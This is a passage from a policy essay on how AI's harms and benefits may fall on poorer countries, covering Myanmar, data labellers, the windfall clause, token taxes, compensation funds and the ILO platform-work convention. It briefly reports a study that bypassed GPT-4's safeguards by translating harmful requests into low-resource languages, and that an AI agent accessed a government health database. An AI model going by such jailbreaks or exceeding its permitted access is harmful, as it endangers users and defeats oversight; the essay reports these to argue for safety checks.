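*Insights and Pitfalls*, a later article on selection bias, points out that such disputes often depend on what the cases are supposed to explain. The three cases are a badly skewed sample for judging whether poorer countries usually gain from new technology, so the lesson that technology tends to harm them is weak. The lesson that powerless people seldom get compensation when they are harmed still stands, because the successful technologies are not counterexamples to it.

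The choice of cases also matters politically. Nigeria's vice president told the UN, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," and Argentina's president promised not to regulate AI in advance. A government that remembers waiting for HIV drugs and vaccines may see getting AI too late as the greater danger.

### Local causes

Arguably, bad governments and employers did much of the damage in these cases, and more careful technology companies would have changed little. Myanmar's army drove out the Rohingya and would probably have done so without Facebook. Thabo Mbeki's government delayed HIV treatment in South Africa. Sama, not OpenAI, set the wages of Sama's data labellers.

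This is a good reason not to blame Facebook for the whole expulsion, but it doesn't excuse the company for failing to hire enough reviewers, which would have cost it very little. Nobody knows how many killings Facebook contributed to, but even 1% of the estimated 6,700 violent deaths in the first month would be 67 people. The objection is much weaker for climate change, because a better government in Niger could have reduced the damage from heat but couldn't have prevented the warming.

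Local causes will probably matter a great deal for AGI. Rethink Priorities expects AI to help governments that already work fairly well, for example by detecting tax fraud, and to help repressive ones watch their citizens. Anthony and colleagues add that many of the same harms affect marginalised people in Europe and North America, so a person's power may matter more than their nationality. Foreign developers therefore probably could not prevent most of the harm by themselves. They could still be responsible for what they sell to a dictator and for leaving out safeguards to save money.

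### Cheap copies

Comparing AI with the earlier technologies can be useful despite their many differences, since a difference matters only if it affects the lesson being drawn. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and found that many of the lessons don't depend on the two being alike. A comparison can also be useful by showing that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defends comparisons with the internet, consumer products and energy on similar grounds.

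Unlike a steam engine, software costs almost nothing to copy. A country that wanted steam power had to buy an engine and keep it in coal, while anyone with a phone and a connection can try a chatbot. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. As with earlier technologies, though, a smaller share of people use it in these countries than in rich ones. Developing countries have about 84% of the world's people, which implies that roughly one person in eight there uses AI, compared with more than one in four in rich countries. In many low-income countries the share is close to 5%.

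AI is cheap to copy, which weakens the lesson that poorer countries have to wait decades for new technology. They may still have to wait for the most capable systems, since running an AI agent for hours takes far more computing power than answering a question. Even free access doesn't guarantee much benefit. UNDP notes that the One Laptop per Child programme gave computers to schools, but many were left unused or were misused because teachers had no training and internet connections were poor.

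Myanmar's experience is a reason to worry about fast, cheap access. Abungu and colleagues note that the share of its people online rose from less than 1% in 2011 to about 44% in 2020. Facebook's moderation fell far behind. Developing countries have a large share of AI users, but this may not give them much influence over AI companies, because free users bring in little money. The lesson about neglected safeguards in small markets therefore still applies, and cheap copying may make the problem worse.

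AI is also developing much faster than courts decide cases. Motaung waited more than two years just to learn that he could sue Meta in Kenya. At that pace, a claim over harm from one AI model might not reach trial until several newer models had been released.

### Dangers that rich countries share

Some dangers from AI threaten everyone, unlike a false rumour in Mandalay, which put nobody in California at risk. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that individual countries can't contain these dangers, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Finland and Norway had just launched an appeal, supported by 22 leaders, for testing and common standards. Rich countries have strong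 selfish reasons to prevent an AI-assisted pandemic or a loss of human control over AI, and poorer countries would benefit if they succeeded.

However, climate change has harmed rich countries too, and that has not been enough to make them stop emitting. The ozone layer is a more hopeful precedent. Since 1991 rich countries have paid billions of dollars into a fund that helps developing countries stop using chemicals that destroy ozone. But the fund pays for switching to other chemicals and doesn't compensate people for harms such as skin cancer. Rich countries paid because they needed developing countries to cooperate, and they would have no such reason to compensate call-centre workers in Manila who lose their jobs to AGI.

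They may also protect themselves by keeping the technology from others. Hatz cites an argument that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Critics say the treaty divided the world into nuclear states and the rest. Pakistan's foreign minister raised a similar worry about slowing AI: "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping."

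A shared danger can still do more damage in poorer countries. *Will AI resilience protect developing nations* notes that many developing countries lack defences such as good health care, pandemic plans, reliable supply chains and personal contacts at the leading AI companies. Myanmar is a poor guide to how rich countries will treat catastrophic risks, because those risks endanger rich countries too. But this shared danger gives little reason to expect them to do better on lost exports, products that are unsafe in less widely spoken languages, or compensation.

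### When nobody needs the workers

Sama's labellers had some bargaining power because their clients needed human labels. AGI could remove that bargaining power. In the earlier example, a labeller's best alternative paid $1 an hour and her work was worth $10. If software can produce the same labels for $3 an hour, the client will pay her no more than $3. If the cost falls to 80 cents, the client won't hire her at any wage she would accept, and it would lose nothing if labellers went on strike.

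Lechuga López and Lara describe this as a shift "from exploitation to exclusion". In their worst case, poorer countries matter mainly for their land and natural resources, which machines could extract with few local workers. Even then, people with capital and foreign connections would stay part of the world economy, so a country's average income could hold up while most of its people became poorer. Rethink Priorities argues that elites in many countries accepted better government partly because they needed a productive workforce, which is a historical reason to share Tadepalli's worry about governments that don't need workers.

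This is the most serious objection to using data labelling as a guide, because the remedies that case suggests (unions, minimum wages and longer notice periods) help only people who have jobs. The argument's conclusion is no less worrying, since people whom nobody needs to employ have even less power to demand compensation. India's hand spinners are a closer precedent, because British mill owners did not employ them and the spinners could not have hurt the mills by stopping work.

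Exclusion on this scale would require capable robots as well as AGI, and people can have influence without being needed as workers. Africans with HIV could not threaten a strike against drug companies, but protests, competition and foreign aid still got them treatment. But they came to depend on donors, who can withdraw their funding.

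## Proposals for sharing AI's benefits and paying for its harms

### Why anyone would owe anything

Anyone who wants AI companies to share their gains has to explain why people who did nothing to build AI should receive a share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. Gabriel works for Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would presumably have to pay.

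Gabriel and Kasirzadeh begin with human rights. The Universal Declaration of 1948 includes a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits", but they make a narrower argument. People have rights to basics such as food and health care, they argue, and so have a claim to a technology when it is the only way, or the best practical way, to provide these basics. HIV drugs are a clear example. The main objection, which Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept as a limit of their argument, is that the claim ends once people have the basics, so it would give most Malaysians no share of AI's profits.

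Their argument from beneficence, that anyone who can do an enormous amount of good with little sacrifice ought to do it, has no such limit. Critics can point out that advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small compared with the possible gain, but some philosophers think the size of a sacrifice doesn't depend on what it achieves. A better reply may be that most of the cost comes before anyone shares anything, and letting one more person use a finished model costs little.

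A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. Nobody earns their place of birth, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think fortunate people and companies should help even out the chances. Libertarians such as Robert Nozick would answer that bad luck is not an injustice, and that we owe a remedy only to people we have wronged.

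AI companies also depend on knowledge that other people produced, from centuries-old logic to the public writing they use to train their models. Nozick argued that people need not pay for benefits that simply come their way, but AI companies actively collect this material on an industrial scale. It is harder to show that a fisherman on a remote island contributed anything, though Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace contributions that finely, so it is best to share the benefits widely. The argument that companies owe something for using other people's knowledge applies to AI more directly than the other arguments do. However, it may support paying the most to people whose writing the companies used most, many of whom live in rich countries.

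The rules of world trade and finance affect everyone, and some of them favour rich countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that those who benefit from an unfair system share a duty to correct it. One objection is that governments wrote the rules and should pay first. They reply that when governments fail, the duty passes to others who are able to help. An awkward consequence is that companies owe more when governments do less.

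None of these arguments determines how much anyone owes, and all of them allow inventors to keep a larger share than other people. They also cover gains but not damage, so a company could satisfy them by providing a cheap chatbot in Kenya while paying nothing to a moderator who developed PTSD.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list past injustice and the imposition of risk as further grounds, but don't develop them. Claims based on past injustice would have particular debtors and creditors, and would meet Nozick's objection, since he agreed that past wrongs call for a remedy. The imposition of risk could justify payments before any harm occurs. If AI gives each of the world's 8.2 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, and we value a death at $1 million, each person would be owed $1 a year, for a total of $8.2 billion a year. Payment wouldn't make the risk acceptable to people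 who would have refused it, but it would give companies a reason to reduce the risk.

### The main proposals

| Proposal | Who pays | How much | Who decides | What compels payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | AI companies that sign | 1% to 50% of very large profits | Distributors whom nobody has yet chosen | A contract, once signed |
| Token tax | AI companies, and probably their users | 10% of the price, for example | The country where people use the AI | Tax law |
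| Shared computing power and models | Rich governments, donors and companies | Whatever they offer | Mostly the givers | Usually nothing |
| Compensation fund | AI companies, through a levy | Depends on the claims | Member governments | A treaty and national laws |
| Checks before launch | The company | The cost of staff and tests | A regulator | Loss of access to the market |
| Labour standards | Platforms and outsourcing firms | At least the minimum wage, for employees | Countries that ratify | Labour law and courts |

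### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

World output is now roughly $120 trillion, so a company would owe nothing on its first $120 billion of yearly profit. If it made $200 billion, it would owe 1% of the remaining $80 billion, or $800 million. That is about as much as all contributors have pledged to the UN's loss and damage fund since 2023, but only 0.4% of the company's profit.

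The sums become large only if AI transforms the economy. O'Keefe and his co-authors imagine a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars:

| Part of the profit | Rate | Owed |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Remaining $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total: $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

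The company would keep more than 90% of its profit. The money would come to about $49 each if ten billion people shared it equally, or about $700 each if it went only to the roughly 700 million people now in extreme poverty. The choice of recipients therefore matters at least as much as the rates, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave that choice to later research. If the money went through national governments, some of it would probably end up with officials and their friends.

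A signed clause would be legally binding, but no company has to sign one. O'Keefe and his co-authors hoped companies would sign while a windfall still looked unlikely, because the promise would then cost little. For a company with a 1% chance of such profits by 2060, they put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million. A direct calculation at their 10% discount rate gives about $1 billion, which a large technology company could still afford. But a company that now sees a 20% chance would face a cost twenty times as high, and the shorter wait would raise it further, so the best time to get signatures may already have passed.

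The climate negotiations are a discouraging precedent, since richer countries rejected Vanuatu's formula for contributions and eventually accepted only a voluntary fund. A more directly relevant precedent is OpenAI, which originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, noted reports that the company planned to drop this model to attract investors, and it removed the cap that October. The non-profit received about 26% of the shares instead. Those shares could be worth a great deal, but people in other countries can't rely much on a promise that a company can renegotiate when money is at stake. A windfall clause would need a beneficiary who could take the company to court.

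Companies might also hide their profits. According to Tax Observatory's *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026), multinational companies in extractive industries record about 12 cents of each dollar of profit in low-tax places, but about 20 cents of each extra dollar they make in a boom. If the $5 trillion company could avoid having a fifth of its profit counted under the clause, its donation would fall by 41%, from $488 billion to $288 billion, because all of the hidden profit would have been in the 20% band. Counting the worldwide profit of the whole corporate group would help prevent this.

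A company that signed would still have a reason to earn more, since it would keep at least half of every extra dollar. The greater problem is that a competitor that hadn't signed would keep the whole dollar and could spend more on research.

### Taxes on AI use

O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that taxing windfall profits might be better than relying on donations, because elected governments would decide how to spend the money. But governments usually spend tax revenue at home. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit* describes American support for sharing AI's wealth with the public, and quotes a 2025 presidential order for a national wealth fund "for the sole benefit of American citizens".

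A token tax would give other countries some revenue of their own. Tokens are the words and parts of words that AI models read and write, and companies often charge by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, suggest adding a percentage to the customer's bill and sending that money to the government of the country where the customer uses the model. Companies couldn't reduce the tax by moving profits to a tax haven. The cloud companies that run the models would check the number of tokens. If they couldn't, they would apply a rate based on average use, and inspect the model's inner workings only as a last resort.

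Such a tax would raise little in countries where few people pay for AI. If a million Kenyans each spent $20 a month, a 10% tax would raise $24 million a year, or about 40 cents for each person in Kenya. The tax would also not apply to much of the AI use that replaces workers. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment, so a Nairobi shop that replaced its bookkeeper with AI would presumably pay nothing. And if an American bank replaced a call centre in Manila with AI, the AI would be used in America, so the Philippines would lose the jobs without collecting any of the tax.

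The tax could also be unfair to speakers of some languages, because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. If a question takes three times as many tokens in Burmese as in English, a Burmese speaker who pays by the token pays three times the price and three times the tax. Irwin and his co-authors would set different rates to allow for this. They have not yet worked out how to tax companies that run free models on their own computers and so have no bill to tax.

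Such a tax can be hard to keep in place, as countries that taxed digital services have found. In 2025 Canada abandoned its digital services tax after President Trump broke off trade talks over it, and India dropped its tax on online advertising while trying to avoid American tariffs. Irwin and colleagues themselves consider the objection that AI superpowers could veto a token tax. Smaller countries might find it easier to apply their ordinary sales taxes to AI subscriptions, because those taxes don't single out American companies.

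### Shared computing power and models

Instead of giving money, companies and governments could share the chips, data and training needed to build AI, or give people access to finished models. Dennis and colleagues suggest a shared pool of computing power, modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member states share its costs. Governments could also subsidise cloud computing for developers in poorer countries, and companies could charge less there. In January 2025 a leading chatbot subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries.

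Companies may do some of this anyway to win customers. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a cheaper plan in India for less than $5 a month. Dennis and her co-authors acknowledge that benefit sharing could be redundant if market forces spread AI quickly enough. Companies are much less likely to pay for a model that works well in a language with few customers, or for the electricity and internet connections that people need to use AI.

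Once farmers had the seeds of the Green Revolution, nobody could take them back. An AI model that anyone can download is similar, but a company or government can switch off access to a cloud service. Dennis and colleagues warn that providers could use this power to demand political support, or require a country to buy only their cloud services. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. A country that both want as a partner may be able to get better terms, but a small country that neither needs has little to bargain with.

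Unlike seeds, though, a powerful model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Downloadable models appeal to poorer countries because nobody can withdraw them, but this also means that nobody can recall a dangerous one. Access through a company's own servers is safer, because the company can watch for misuse and block it. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) looks for ways to balance access and safety, and warns that billions of people could otherwise miss out. A sensible compromise may be to release models freely when they pose little danger, and offer the most capable ones through controlled access under contracts that a company can't cancel for political reasons.

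Shared resources could also go mainly to people who are already well off. Dennis and colleagues cite a study of sub-Saharan Africa in which 47% of city residents had internet access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Free computing power would first help software developers in Lagos and Nairobi, and it might take years to help a farmer, if it ever did. Cash would be more flexible, but outsiders would have to choose between paying people directly, which local governments may resent, and paying those governments, which may misuse the money.

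### A compensation fund

Sharing AI's benefits would not compensate the particular people AI harms. A fund could compensate them without making each of them sue an American company. The international funds that have compensated people for oil spills since the 1970s are a working precedent. When a tanker's owner or insurer can't cover the damage, companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea pay the rest, in proportion to how much they receive. A fisherman has to prove his losses, but not that anyone was negligent.

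An AI fund could charge companies a small percentage of their sales in member countries. If those sales came to $100 billion a year, a 0.5% levy would raise $500 million, enough to pay about 106,000 people $4,700 each, the average payment in Facebook's settlement with its American moderators. The fund could pay people directly, for example by mobile money, so that less of the money would be held up in national treasuries.

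The United States never joined the main oil spill fund, and China takes part only on behalf of Hong Kong. The fund works without them because it collects money from companies that receive oil in its member countries. An AI fund could start the same way, but if only poorer countries joined, it would have few AI sales to collect money from.

Proving what caused a harm would be harder for AI than for oil spills. Inspectors can often match a slick to a ship, and a content moderator can produce a diagnosis and work records. But a worker in Manila may not know whether her employer closed because of AI or a recession. The fund would probably have to cover a short list of harms that people can document, and leave taxes and aid to compensate for lost exports. It would also need a right to reclaim money from careless companies. Otherwise, a company that neglected safety would pay no more than a careful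 one of the same size.

### Checks before launch

Compensation cannot help people who have already been killed, so regulators could also require safety checks before a company launches a product in a new country. The company would have to show that it has tested its safeguards in the main local languages, assessed the risk of violence and named someone who can act on complaints. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University translated harmful requests into Zulu and other languages with little online text. By trying each request in several of these languages, they got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 1% in English. Newer models may do better, but a regulator could still require evidence of that.

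Facebook would have failed such a check in Myanmar. If the rule had required one reviewer for every 100,000 users, Facebook would have needed 73 Burmese-speaking reviewers in 2015, when it had about four. Employing that many would have cost $876,000 a year at the highest wage Facebook later paid through its contractor in Kuala Lumpur. They might have limited the rumours that led to mob attacks, though probably not the army's campaign.

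It is less clear who should carry out the checks. Myanmar's government treated the Rohingya as illegal immigrants, and would have been a poor judge of whether Facebook was protecting them. A repressive government could also use its power over a launch to demand censorship. Independent auditors who publish their results would be safer. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of important new features before launching them, and to publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language. Extending these duties to every country where a platform operates would protect people whose governments are weak or hostile.

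A strict rule on the number of reviewers might lead companies to avoid small markets. People who speak a language with 50,000 speakers would then be spared the rumours an AI system can spread, but they would also lose its health advice. The number of reviewers should therefore depend on the number of users and the risk of violence, and a company could start with a small trial.

### Labour standards

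Labour standards have advanced further than the other proposals. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted its first treaty on work through digital platforms, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) notes that the treaty covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation, as well as driving and deliveries.

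The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) requires countries to protect all platform workers' health and their right to organise, and to let them leave a situation that seriously endangers them. De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that this should protect online workers from having to keep viewing harmful content. De Stefano, a law professor who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, tends to read unclear passages in workers' favour.

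The rules on pay are weaker. Employees must receive at least the minimum wage, but governments only have to consider extending it to the self-employed. That leaves out many people who label data from home, unless a court decides that they are employees. The convention helps them a little, because under it countries should decide who is an employee mainly by looking at how people work and get paid. De Stefano concludes that a company can't escape its duties merely by calling someone self-employed in a contract.

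Kenyan courts have yet to decide whether Meta was the moderators' employer. The convention requires countries to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries but does not fix the division, so Kenya could still put all of it on the contractor. It is also uncertain whether the convention covers a firm like Sama, which employed people in an office on monthly salaries. Its definition of a platform requires "automated decision-making systems", which clearly fits Remotasks better. A simpler national rule would make the client pay whatever its contractor fails to pay.

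Workers would also gain if they could rely on local law. The convention provides that local law should "preferably" apply, but it allows exceptions and takes contracts into account. De Stefano argues that a contract clause requiring workers to bring claims in a distant court would conflict with their right to an accessible remedy. Courts may not agree, and the ILO ran out of time to finish the more detailed guidance meant to accompany the convention.

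The convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it can't bind any country before June 2027. Members must put it before their national authorities within twelve months of its adoption, according to National Law Review, but they don't have to ratify it. BWI's *Mauritius* reports that unions in Mauritius were still urging their government to ratify it in September 2026.

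Le Poidevin reported for Reuters that China and South Africa voted for the ILO's gig-work convention and the United States voted against it. The American delegate said that rigid rules would hinder innovation and harm the workers they were meant to help. India's government abstained, although Policy Circle's *ILO gig-work convention exposes gaps in India’s labour laws* notes that India's employer and worker delegates both voted yes. Bangladesh also abstained. Kenya can still apply the rules to work in Nairobi despite American opposition.

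### What companies and governments have promised

The first principle in OpenAI's charter is "broadly distributed benefits", and its foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and protection against AI's dangers. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These donations could become very large, but neither promise reserves a set share for poorer countries or gives anyone there a right to claim it. Anthropic's legal form lets it weigh the public benefit against its shareholders' interests, but Dennis and colleagues point out that it doesn't require the company to redistribute profits.

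Governments have promised much less. Dennis and her co-authors list an American partnership worth $100 million for AI in developing countries, and a similar sum from Britain, Canada, the United States and others for Africa. Both promises predate the American aid cuts of 2025, so it is unclear how much of the money will arrive. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a global fund with a target of $3 billion, about 45 cents for each person in developing countries. It would pay for skills, data and computing power, but would not compensate anyone for harm. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits, but its commitments are voluntary.

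Among developing countries, China has by far the most influence, because it builds leading models. India has some as a huge market and host of the New Delhi summit. Other developing countries have the most influence in bodies where every country has a vote. They helped pass the ILO convention despite American opposition, and in February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel can advise governments but can't regulate companies. Poorer countries can also take part in the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which can't make anyone pay.

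Poorer countries' strongest powers may be at home, where they can tax AI subscriptions and decide who is liable to workers, but competition for investment makes these powers hard to use. In December 2024 Kenya's president, William Ruto, backed a change in the law that would protect foreign companies from lawsuits by their contractors' workers. Leaders who want the jobs may give up legal rights that workers have spent years trying to enforce. A common rule for the African Union's 55 members would make it harder for clients to play Nairobi off against Accra or Kampala, though clients could still send the work outside Africa, to Manila for example.
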